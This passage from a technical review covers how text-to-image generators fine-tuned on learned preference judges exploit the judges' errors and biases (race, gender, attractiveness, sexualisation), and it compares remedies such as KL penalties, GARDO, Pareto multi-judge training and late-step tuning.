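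The first test used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike" and a classifier that sorts images by how sexual they are. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. Such classifiers may flag women's bodies more readily, so Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured how much of each person was bare skin. This measure rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones.

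PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, may be part of the reason. An earlier audit led by Abdel Magid found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. But nobody has retrained PickScore without sexual material to see whether the effect disappears.

In the second test, Abdel Magid and colleagues checked whether optimisation preserves a person's apparent race when the prompt does not mention it. They searched for starting noise from which a prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" produced, for example, a Black woman. They then optimised that noise with a judge, using the same prompt. The table gives the share of non-White subjects who became White.

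| Judge | Non-White subjects who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White subjects nearly always stayed White. The audit also ran the optimisation in reverse, lowering the judge's score, to test whether the images were only drifting back to what the generators usually draw. Drift was plausible because noise that produces a Black doctor from a neutral prompt is hard to find, but it would have made non-White subjects White in both directions. In the reverse runs, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more subjects of other races became Black. The judges' scores must therefore account for much of the change.

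The exact percentages are less certain because CLIP was also used to classify the images. Abdel Magid and colleagues took photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender, averaged the CLIP embeddings for each group, and assigned each generated image to the group with the nearest average. But CLIP was also one of the judges being tested, and another, HPS, is a fine-tuned version of it. Optimising an image for either judge can change its CLIP embedding more than its appearance, so the classifier may have registered a change of race in some images where a viewer would see none. This is less of a problem for ImageReward, which is built on BLIP. The percentages also can't be used to rank the judges by bias, because each judge had its own weight w, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS.

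### Attractive faces and a generator's weights

Changing the noise shows which images a judge's gradient leads to, but not what a generator would learn. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used DRaFT to train the weights of a face generator on PickScore. They generated 1,000 faces from the same starting noise before and after training, and classified them with a network trained on labelled photographs. The faces became younger and more often female, and many non-White faces became White. This supports the audit's finding, though the experiment used only one generator and one judge.

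One explanation for the bias starts with the people who make the choices. In one study, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real faces, participants tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive, even when told to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

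Preference models have the same tendency. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, perhaps because its annotators' instructions emphasised fidelity and fit to the prompt. CLIP showed no such pattern, which suggests the bias came from the preference training.

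This preference can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the noise with HPSv2.1. Predicted attractiveness, which another network scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

The effect on gender depends on the judge and the prompt. Optimising 300 portraits with HPSv2.1 changed 61 men into women and 3 women into men. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit of occupation prompts, optimising with ImageReward changed more than 39 per cent of women into men.

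### Scoring matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested judges without optimising anything. They used three collections of matched images, in which the same scene or portrait appears with people of different races and genders. For each judge and prompt, they fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

If a judge ignored race and gender, every coefficient except β₀ would be close to zero. β₂ is the average gap between women and men, and β₃ allows that gap to differ between races. The pairs are imperfectly matched, since some also differ in details such as earrings or the background.

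The largest gender gaps were mostly for occupations. Judges tended to score women higher for jobs that employ mostly women in the United States, and men higher for jobs that employ mostly men. But they still scored men higher for many jobs held mostly by women, while the reverse did not happen. The gaps shrank when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, which gave the judges other evidence of the person's job.

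Knowing who usually does a job could help a judge identify a picture when other clues are missing. The same association causes a problem in training, because "a photo of a pilot" describes a male pilot and a female pilot equally well. If the judge scores pictures of men slightly higher every time, training can turn a model that generates mostly male pilots into one that generates almost no women.

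HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". This might explain why optimising with them turned so many subjects White. But in the video study, HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of the seven groups. That study used FLUX-generated images showing full scenes of activities, whereas the audit included close-up faces and prompts about character and occupation. A judge's racial preference may therefore differ from one set of pictures to another.

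Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, found this kind of reversal when changing only the lightness of the skin in a picture. The LAION aesthetic predictor scored darker skin clearly higher on generated faces. On 210 real photographs, it scored lighter skin slightly higher, but mainly it scored the original above both lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of the background by the same amount lowered the score about as much. When HPSv2 picked the best of four versions, it also reversed, choosing darker skin on generated faces and lighter skin on real ones.

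Skin lightness is only one of the features people use to perceive race, so Xu neither confirms nor refutes the audit's racial rankings. But the reversals mean that a test on generated faces may not predict how a judge scores photographs. Generated faces are still the more relevant test for training a generator, since they are what the judge will score.

### Is a counter-biased judge a remedy?

Cai and colleagues propose using the judge trained to favour women to correct a video model that mostly shows men. It reduced the share of men from 90 to 65 per cent. But this judge scores women higher however many the model already shows, so a model that showed no men would get the highest average score. The balance therefore depends on when training stops. The balance also varied between groups, with a final gender score of 0.10 for East Asian people and 0.39 for Black people.

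One proposed remedy is to adjust the mixture of examples that favour men and women until the bias is smallest. With the pairwise loss used for preference models, a mixture in which 60 per cent of pairs favour women gives a score gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This gap pushes the video model towards women more weakly than a more uneven mixture would, but the push continues however many women the model already generates. An even mixture gives a gap of zero and so no push in either direction. A judge that scores one video at a time cannot express a target such as half men and half women, but a loss that compares whole sets of videos, as the Fréchet distance does, could in principle do so.

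Another drawback of the purpose-built judge is that it learned nothing about which picture of a person was better, because its labels for every pair of people depended only on gender. Anyone using it would need a second judge for quality, whose preferences might counteract the first judge's.

Mannering and colleagues instead correct the score of an existing judge:

adjusted score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

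A separate network predicts attractiveness. The constants β₀ and β₁ keep the adjusted score close to the original while making it as independent of attractiveness as possible. If a judge gave attractive faces 2 extra points, β₀ = −2 would remove them. On 9,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator on the adjusted score, and a generator trained this way might learn to exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor. The correction is also designed only to make the judge neutral, so it would not undo an imbalance that the generator already had.

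Both methods require someone to decide what the result should be. For a job in which 80 per cent of workers are women, an equal split gives a gender score of 0, while matching the workforce gives −0.6. Cai and colleagues use 0 as a reference point for measuring bias, but say it is neither a claim about the world nor the right target for every use. They recommend consulting the communities affected.

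A judge can favour some groups even when its makers set no target for who should appear in highly rated images. The makers of the LAION aesthetic predictor set none, yet Taylor and colleagues found that filtering images at a score of 6.5 favoured captions that mentioned women and removed a disproportionate share of those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. They call for evaluation that reflects several views of what looks good instead of a single standard. Counter-biasing a judge can also be used to introduce bias. Cai and colleagues only had to swap the labels to turn a judge that favoured women into one that favoured men.

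## Ways to limit exploitation of a fixed judge

Some remedies change what the judge rewards, for example by adding a judge for artifacts, training one with the opposite bias, or letting part of the judge keep learning, as AdvFD does. Most of the others keep the judge unchanged and limit how closely training follows its score.

### The KL penalty

The usual limit charges the trained model for moving away from its starting distribution. Training maximises

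average score − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where p is the trained model's distribution of images for a prompt, p_ref is the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof of where this leads. Define

p*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r is the judge's score and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals

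β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is p*.

The earlier example of plain, good and broken pictures used the same reweighting, with λ = 1/β, so the pictures' true quality fell once β dropped below about 0.1. The penalty only limits how much the broken pictures' inflated score counts. It does not correct the judge, and broken pictures become more common at any β. A β large enough to keep them rare also limits the increase in good pictures.

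Researchers cannot compute this divergence exactly for a diffusion model's finished images, so they use the squared difference between the noise predictions of the tuned and original models, summed over the denoising steps. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the right strength varies greatly between generators. When they trained on PickScore, SDXL looked best at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at 10 and did best at 0.1. Each setting they tried took 32 GPU hours.

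In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that this substitute constrains the sampling steps and affects the finished images only indirectly. Their alternative penalises changes in the distribution of generated images. It matched the highest reward of models trained with a KL penalty, with up to 29 per cent more diversity.

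### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Jena and colleagues proved that maximising an average score with no penalty leads to a single picture per prompt. Suppose a generator can make three pictures, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Any mixture averages less than 0.9, so the best generator always makes the first picture. The argument applies to any judge and any training method. It also explains why Clark and colleagues could not prevent this collapse by randomly switching off most of the judge's weights, because the judge's average score over the random choices is still a fixed score with its own best picture.

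The proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution of images, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that only a few images share the top score. If many images shared the top score, the generator could vary among them without lowering its score. Real generators are less flexible than the proof assumes, but Jena and colleagues still saw a severe loss of variety when they trained only small LoRA corrections.

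They call the result "the inevitability of reward hacking", which overstates what they proved. A perfect judge would also lead to one picture per prompt, and that picture could be excellent. The loss of variety therefore comes from the objective, not from the judge's errors, which cause faults such as extra limbs and garish colours. The proof also does not cover scores for whole sets of images, such as the Fréchet distance, because repeating one picture makes those scores worse.

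With a KL penalty, the optimal generator can still make every kind of picture the original could, though some may become extremely rare. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) points out that this optimum also shrinks to the single highest-scoring picture as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero.

### Stopping early and scaling back the weights

Early stopping needs no change to the training method, but somebody has to notice when the images start to deteriorate. Ba and colleagues automated this check in their 2026 work on training with several judges. GPT-4o inspects images at fixed intervals, guided by examples of the early damage each judge tends to cause. When it finds damage, training returns to an earlier saved version of the model. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 test cases, and the inspections added about 0.4 per cent overhead to training. However, the same stopping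 point applies to every prompt, even if some images have begun to deteriorate while others are improving.

Researchers can also weaken the training after it has finished. If LoRA has learned a correction to the weights, they can apply only part of it:

new weights = original weights + α × correction

Jena and colleagues showed that this approximates a penalty on changes to the weights. For example, if a single weight θ starts at 0 and the loss is (θ − 2)², the loss is lowest at θ = 2. Adding a penalty cθ² moves the lowest point to θ = 2/(1 + c), so c = 1 gives θ = 1, the same result as α = 0.5. The general result assumes that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped around the trained weights.

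Trying another α takes no new training, unlike trying another KL penalty. But neither method is reliably better. When Jena and colleagues plotted the judge's score against diversity, scaling usually gave the better trade-off for generators trained on PickScore, while the KL penalty usually did for those trained on HPSv2.

### Anchoring in Centered Reward Distillation

Centered Reward Distillation, by Zhu and colleagues, uses a KL penalty tied to the pretrained generator to limit the drift that a moving reference copy allows.

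The penalty uses the pretrained generator with classifier-free guidance, because without guidance the generator makes much weaker images and the penalty would pull training towards them. The strength of the penalty is proportional to the judge's score, scaled from 0 to 1, so an image that scores 0.9 is penalized nine times as strongly as one that scores 0.1. This lets poor images change quickly and restrains high-scoring ones, which include any exploits.

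The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training to draw legible text. The last three columns are scores that no method trained on.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

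The new method lost five points of text accuracy but avoided the damage seen with DiffusionNFT. It did no better than Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty, although Zhu and colleagues report that it trains much faster. When they let the moving copy follow the generator more closely, learning sped up further but the pictures turned into plain text on flat backgrounds.

### GARDO: penalising only suspicious scores

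A penalty on every image also slows learning from images that the judge scores correctly. *GARDO* applies the penalty to only about 10 per cent of each batch, choosing the images whose scores look least trustworthy. It compares each image's rank under the training judge with its rank under two others, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

suspicion = share of the batch beaten on the training judge − average share beaten on the other two

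If an image scores higher than 95 per cent of the batch on the training judge, but higher than only 30 and 40 per cent on the two extra judges, its suspicion score is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, where 0.35 is the average for the extra judges. Training uses the extra judges only to select images for the penalty and does not optimise their scores.

GARDO also replaces its reference copy with the current generator when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps if it hasn't. Otherwise the penalty would keep growing as the generator improved. To protect variety, GARDO uses features from the image network DINOv3 to measure how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the group, then multiplies positive advantages by this distance. This shrinks the advantage of near-duplicates without rewarding poor images for being unusual.

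The next table covers separate training runs on GenEval and on legible text. All runs for the same task had the same number of steps.

| Training | Score trained on | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.58 (text) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
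| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO kept almost all of the gain on the trained score and prevented most of the damage to other measures. In the GenEval run, HPSv3 still fell below its starting value. The ordinary penalty raised HPSv3 but produced a much smaller gain on GenEval. The table does not show which method gives better images at the same GenEval score. The diversity figure is not an independent check, because it is an average distance between image embeddings, much like the quantity GARDO rewards.

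In a separate test, generators trained to draw one to nine objects had to draw ten. Those trained with GARDO succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those trained without a penalty and 1 per cent for the original generator.

A fault that all three judges overrate would go unpenalized. This could plausibly happen with malformed objects, since the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed picture higher in most of the artifact pairs that Hong and colleagues tested. Resetting the reference also removes any fixed limit on total drift. When text training continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

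### Flattening the judge's score

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats exploitation as an adversarial attack, a change to an image that fools a network but that people can hardly see. The invisible pixel changes that can raise a CLIP score are an example.

Kim and Sim suspected that the resulting gains in score are fragile, so that a slightly different image would lose them. They therefore train on the lowest score in the neighbourhood of each image x:

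flattened score = min r(x + δ) over small changes δ ≈ r( x − ρ ∇r/‖∇r‖ )

The score rises fastest along its gradient ∇r, so a short step of length ρ in the opposite direction gives roughly the lowest score within that distance. Suppose picture A scores 0.80 and picture B scores 0.90, but a small step lowers A to 0.78 and B to 0.60. Ordinary training favours B, but training on the flattened score, which is the score after the step, favours A.

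They do the same with the generator's weights. Before each update, they find the small weight change that lowers the score most, generate the image with the changed weights, and use the resulting gradient to update the original weights. The judge stays fixed, but each update needs extra computation to find the two changes.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2, before and after adding the flattening. AlignProp is another method that uses the judge's gradient.

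| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |

The training judge's score rose along with the others, so part of the benefit may come from more effective optimisation rather than less exploitation. Kim and Sim also found that sharpness, the gap between the ordinary and flattened scores, correlated at −0.80 with PickScore during training. Both could have changed as training went on, so this does not show that sharpness caused the decline. In a study, 17 participants preferred the flattened versions of larger generators for visual quality in 57 to 65 per cent of comparisons. Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

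Flattening cannot remove errors that affect a wide range of images. If a judge gives higher scores to vivid colours or attractive faces, a slightly altered picture will still have them and still score highly.

### When combining judges helps

Averaging two judges reduces their errors only if the errors differ. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation c, the error of the average has variance

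σ² (1 + c) / 2.

Averaging two judges with equal error variance halves that variance if their errors are unrelated and leaves it unchanged if their errors are identical. The benefit depends on how correlated the errors are on the images the generator is learning to make, where the correlation may be higher than on ordinary pictures. The judges in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* all penalised malformed objects poorly, so averaging them would do little to discourage such objects.

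Ba and colleagues replace the average with a target for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for the prompt and several judges score them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as well on every judge and better on at least one. With two judges, an image scoring (0.8, 0.6) dominates one scoring (0.6, 0.5), but images scoring (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.9) do not dominate each other. The undominated images form the Pareto frontier. Training then moves the scores of dominated images towards the frontier, using optimal transport to match the two sets. Because the generator has already reached the target scores for that prompt, training puts less pressure on it to reach impossible ones.

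When GPT-4o detects damage, the method also drops the judge responsible. In the experiments, only the two stronger judges, ICT and HP, remained, and the frontier could then advance as the generator produced better images. The table compares the results with those of the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

| Judges used in training | Images better on ICT and HP | Better on all four judges | Worse on all four |
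|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| All four, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| All four, ICT and HP weighted four times as heavily | 29.5% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

A weighted average of HP, CLIP, HPS and ICT gave fewer joint improvements than HP alone. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the Pareto method to a weighted average of all four judges 79.6 per cent of the time, but to HP alone only 61.3 per cent of the time. Much of the gain may therefore come from relying on a better judge. Preparing the frontiers took about 12 per cent of the training time.

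Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use some of their judges as vetoes. Their preference model was trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different generators. Even so, when they trained the generator on this model alone, its score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They added checklists of what each prompt asks for, and detectors for exploits such as unrequested garbled lettering. These detectors can catch only exploits that someone has already noticed. An image that triggers a detector loses any positive preference reward, but an image that passes gets nothing extra, so the generator cannot raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

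### Using the tuned model only in late steps

Early denoising steps determine a picture's layout, so using the original generator there can add variety, and the tuned one can then refine the image. Jena and colleagues blend the two generators' noise predictions, starting with only the original's and ending with only the tuned one's. Participants in a 36-person study found the results more varied and better looking than those of ordinary DRaFT.

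*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) switches from the untuned generator to the tuned one partway through making an image. With ordinary ReFL, the tuned generator had to handle at least half of the steps to produce high-quality images, because it had learned to make some of its improvements early. ImageReFL therefore trains it mainly on late steps. The method adds noise to a real photograph, has the generator remove it, and updates the generator to raise the judge's score for the result. Every fourth update uses ordinary ReFL, and the usual denoising loss helps prevent overfitting.

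The table shows SDXL trained on HPSv2.1. With ImageReFL, the tuned generator handled only the last 5 of 40 steps.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL throughout | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| ReFL, blended | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
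| ImageReFL, last 5 steps | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

Simply switching halfway recovered more variety than ImageReFL did, but ImageReFL scored higher on the two held-out preference models. Twenty people compared ImageReFL with ReFL in four settings. They judged ImageReFL more varied in 69 to 77 per cent of comparisons. They also judged it more attractive in three settings, but in the fourth they chose it as more attractive in only 46 per cent of comparisons.

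The method has to keep two sets of weights. Late steps can still introduce exploits in texture, colour or lighting. They can do little to correct a wrong number of objects, because the original generator has already set the layout.

### Held-out judges and blind comparisons

A held-out judge is useful only if it doesn't share the training judge's errors. HPSv2 and PickScore are weak checks on each other because both may have inherited the same weaknesses from CLIP. ImageReward and HPSv3 started from other networks, so they are stronger checks on a CLIP-based judge, although they may still share some of its biases from training on similar human preferences. A judge also stops being held out once researchers use it to choose settings. For example, using PickScore to pick the best of 20 saved generators favours those it overrates.

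An average score can rise even when many images get worse. If half the images gain 0.3 and the other half lose 0.1, the average rises by 0.1. Ba and colleagues therefore count how many images improve on every judge, as in the table above.

Measuring variety requires a separate test with several images per prompt. FID isn't ideal for this because it also rises when training changes the style on purpose. Jena and colleagues compare only the spread of the features, using the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, which give the variance along each main direction. If the features of every image shift in the same way, FID rises but this distance stays at zero.

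Human comparisons are still the most direct test. Sorokin and colleagues showed people two rows of images for the same prompt, in random order, and asked separately which row was more varied, which fitted the text better and which looked more attractive. With n independent votes, the standard error of a result near 50 per cent is √(0.25/n). A 60 per cent preference is therefore two standard errors above an even split with 100 votes, but a 55 per cent preference needs 400 votes to be two standard errors above it. Several votes from one person are not fully independent, so real studies need more votes than this.

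Ban and colleagues used Arena for a larger blind test. Training raised the generator FLUX.2-dev's score from about 1,133 to 1,202 points, so people would be expected to prefer the new version about 60 per cent of the time. A stronger generator, Ideogram-4, gained only 20 points, or an expected preference of about 53 per cent. The preference model had also been trained on Arena votes, so people whose tastes differ from those of Arena's users might see less improvement.
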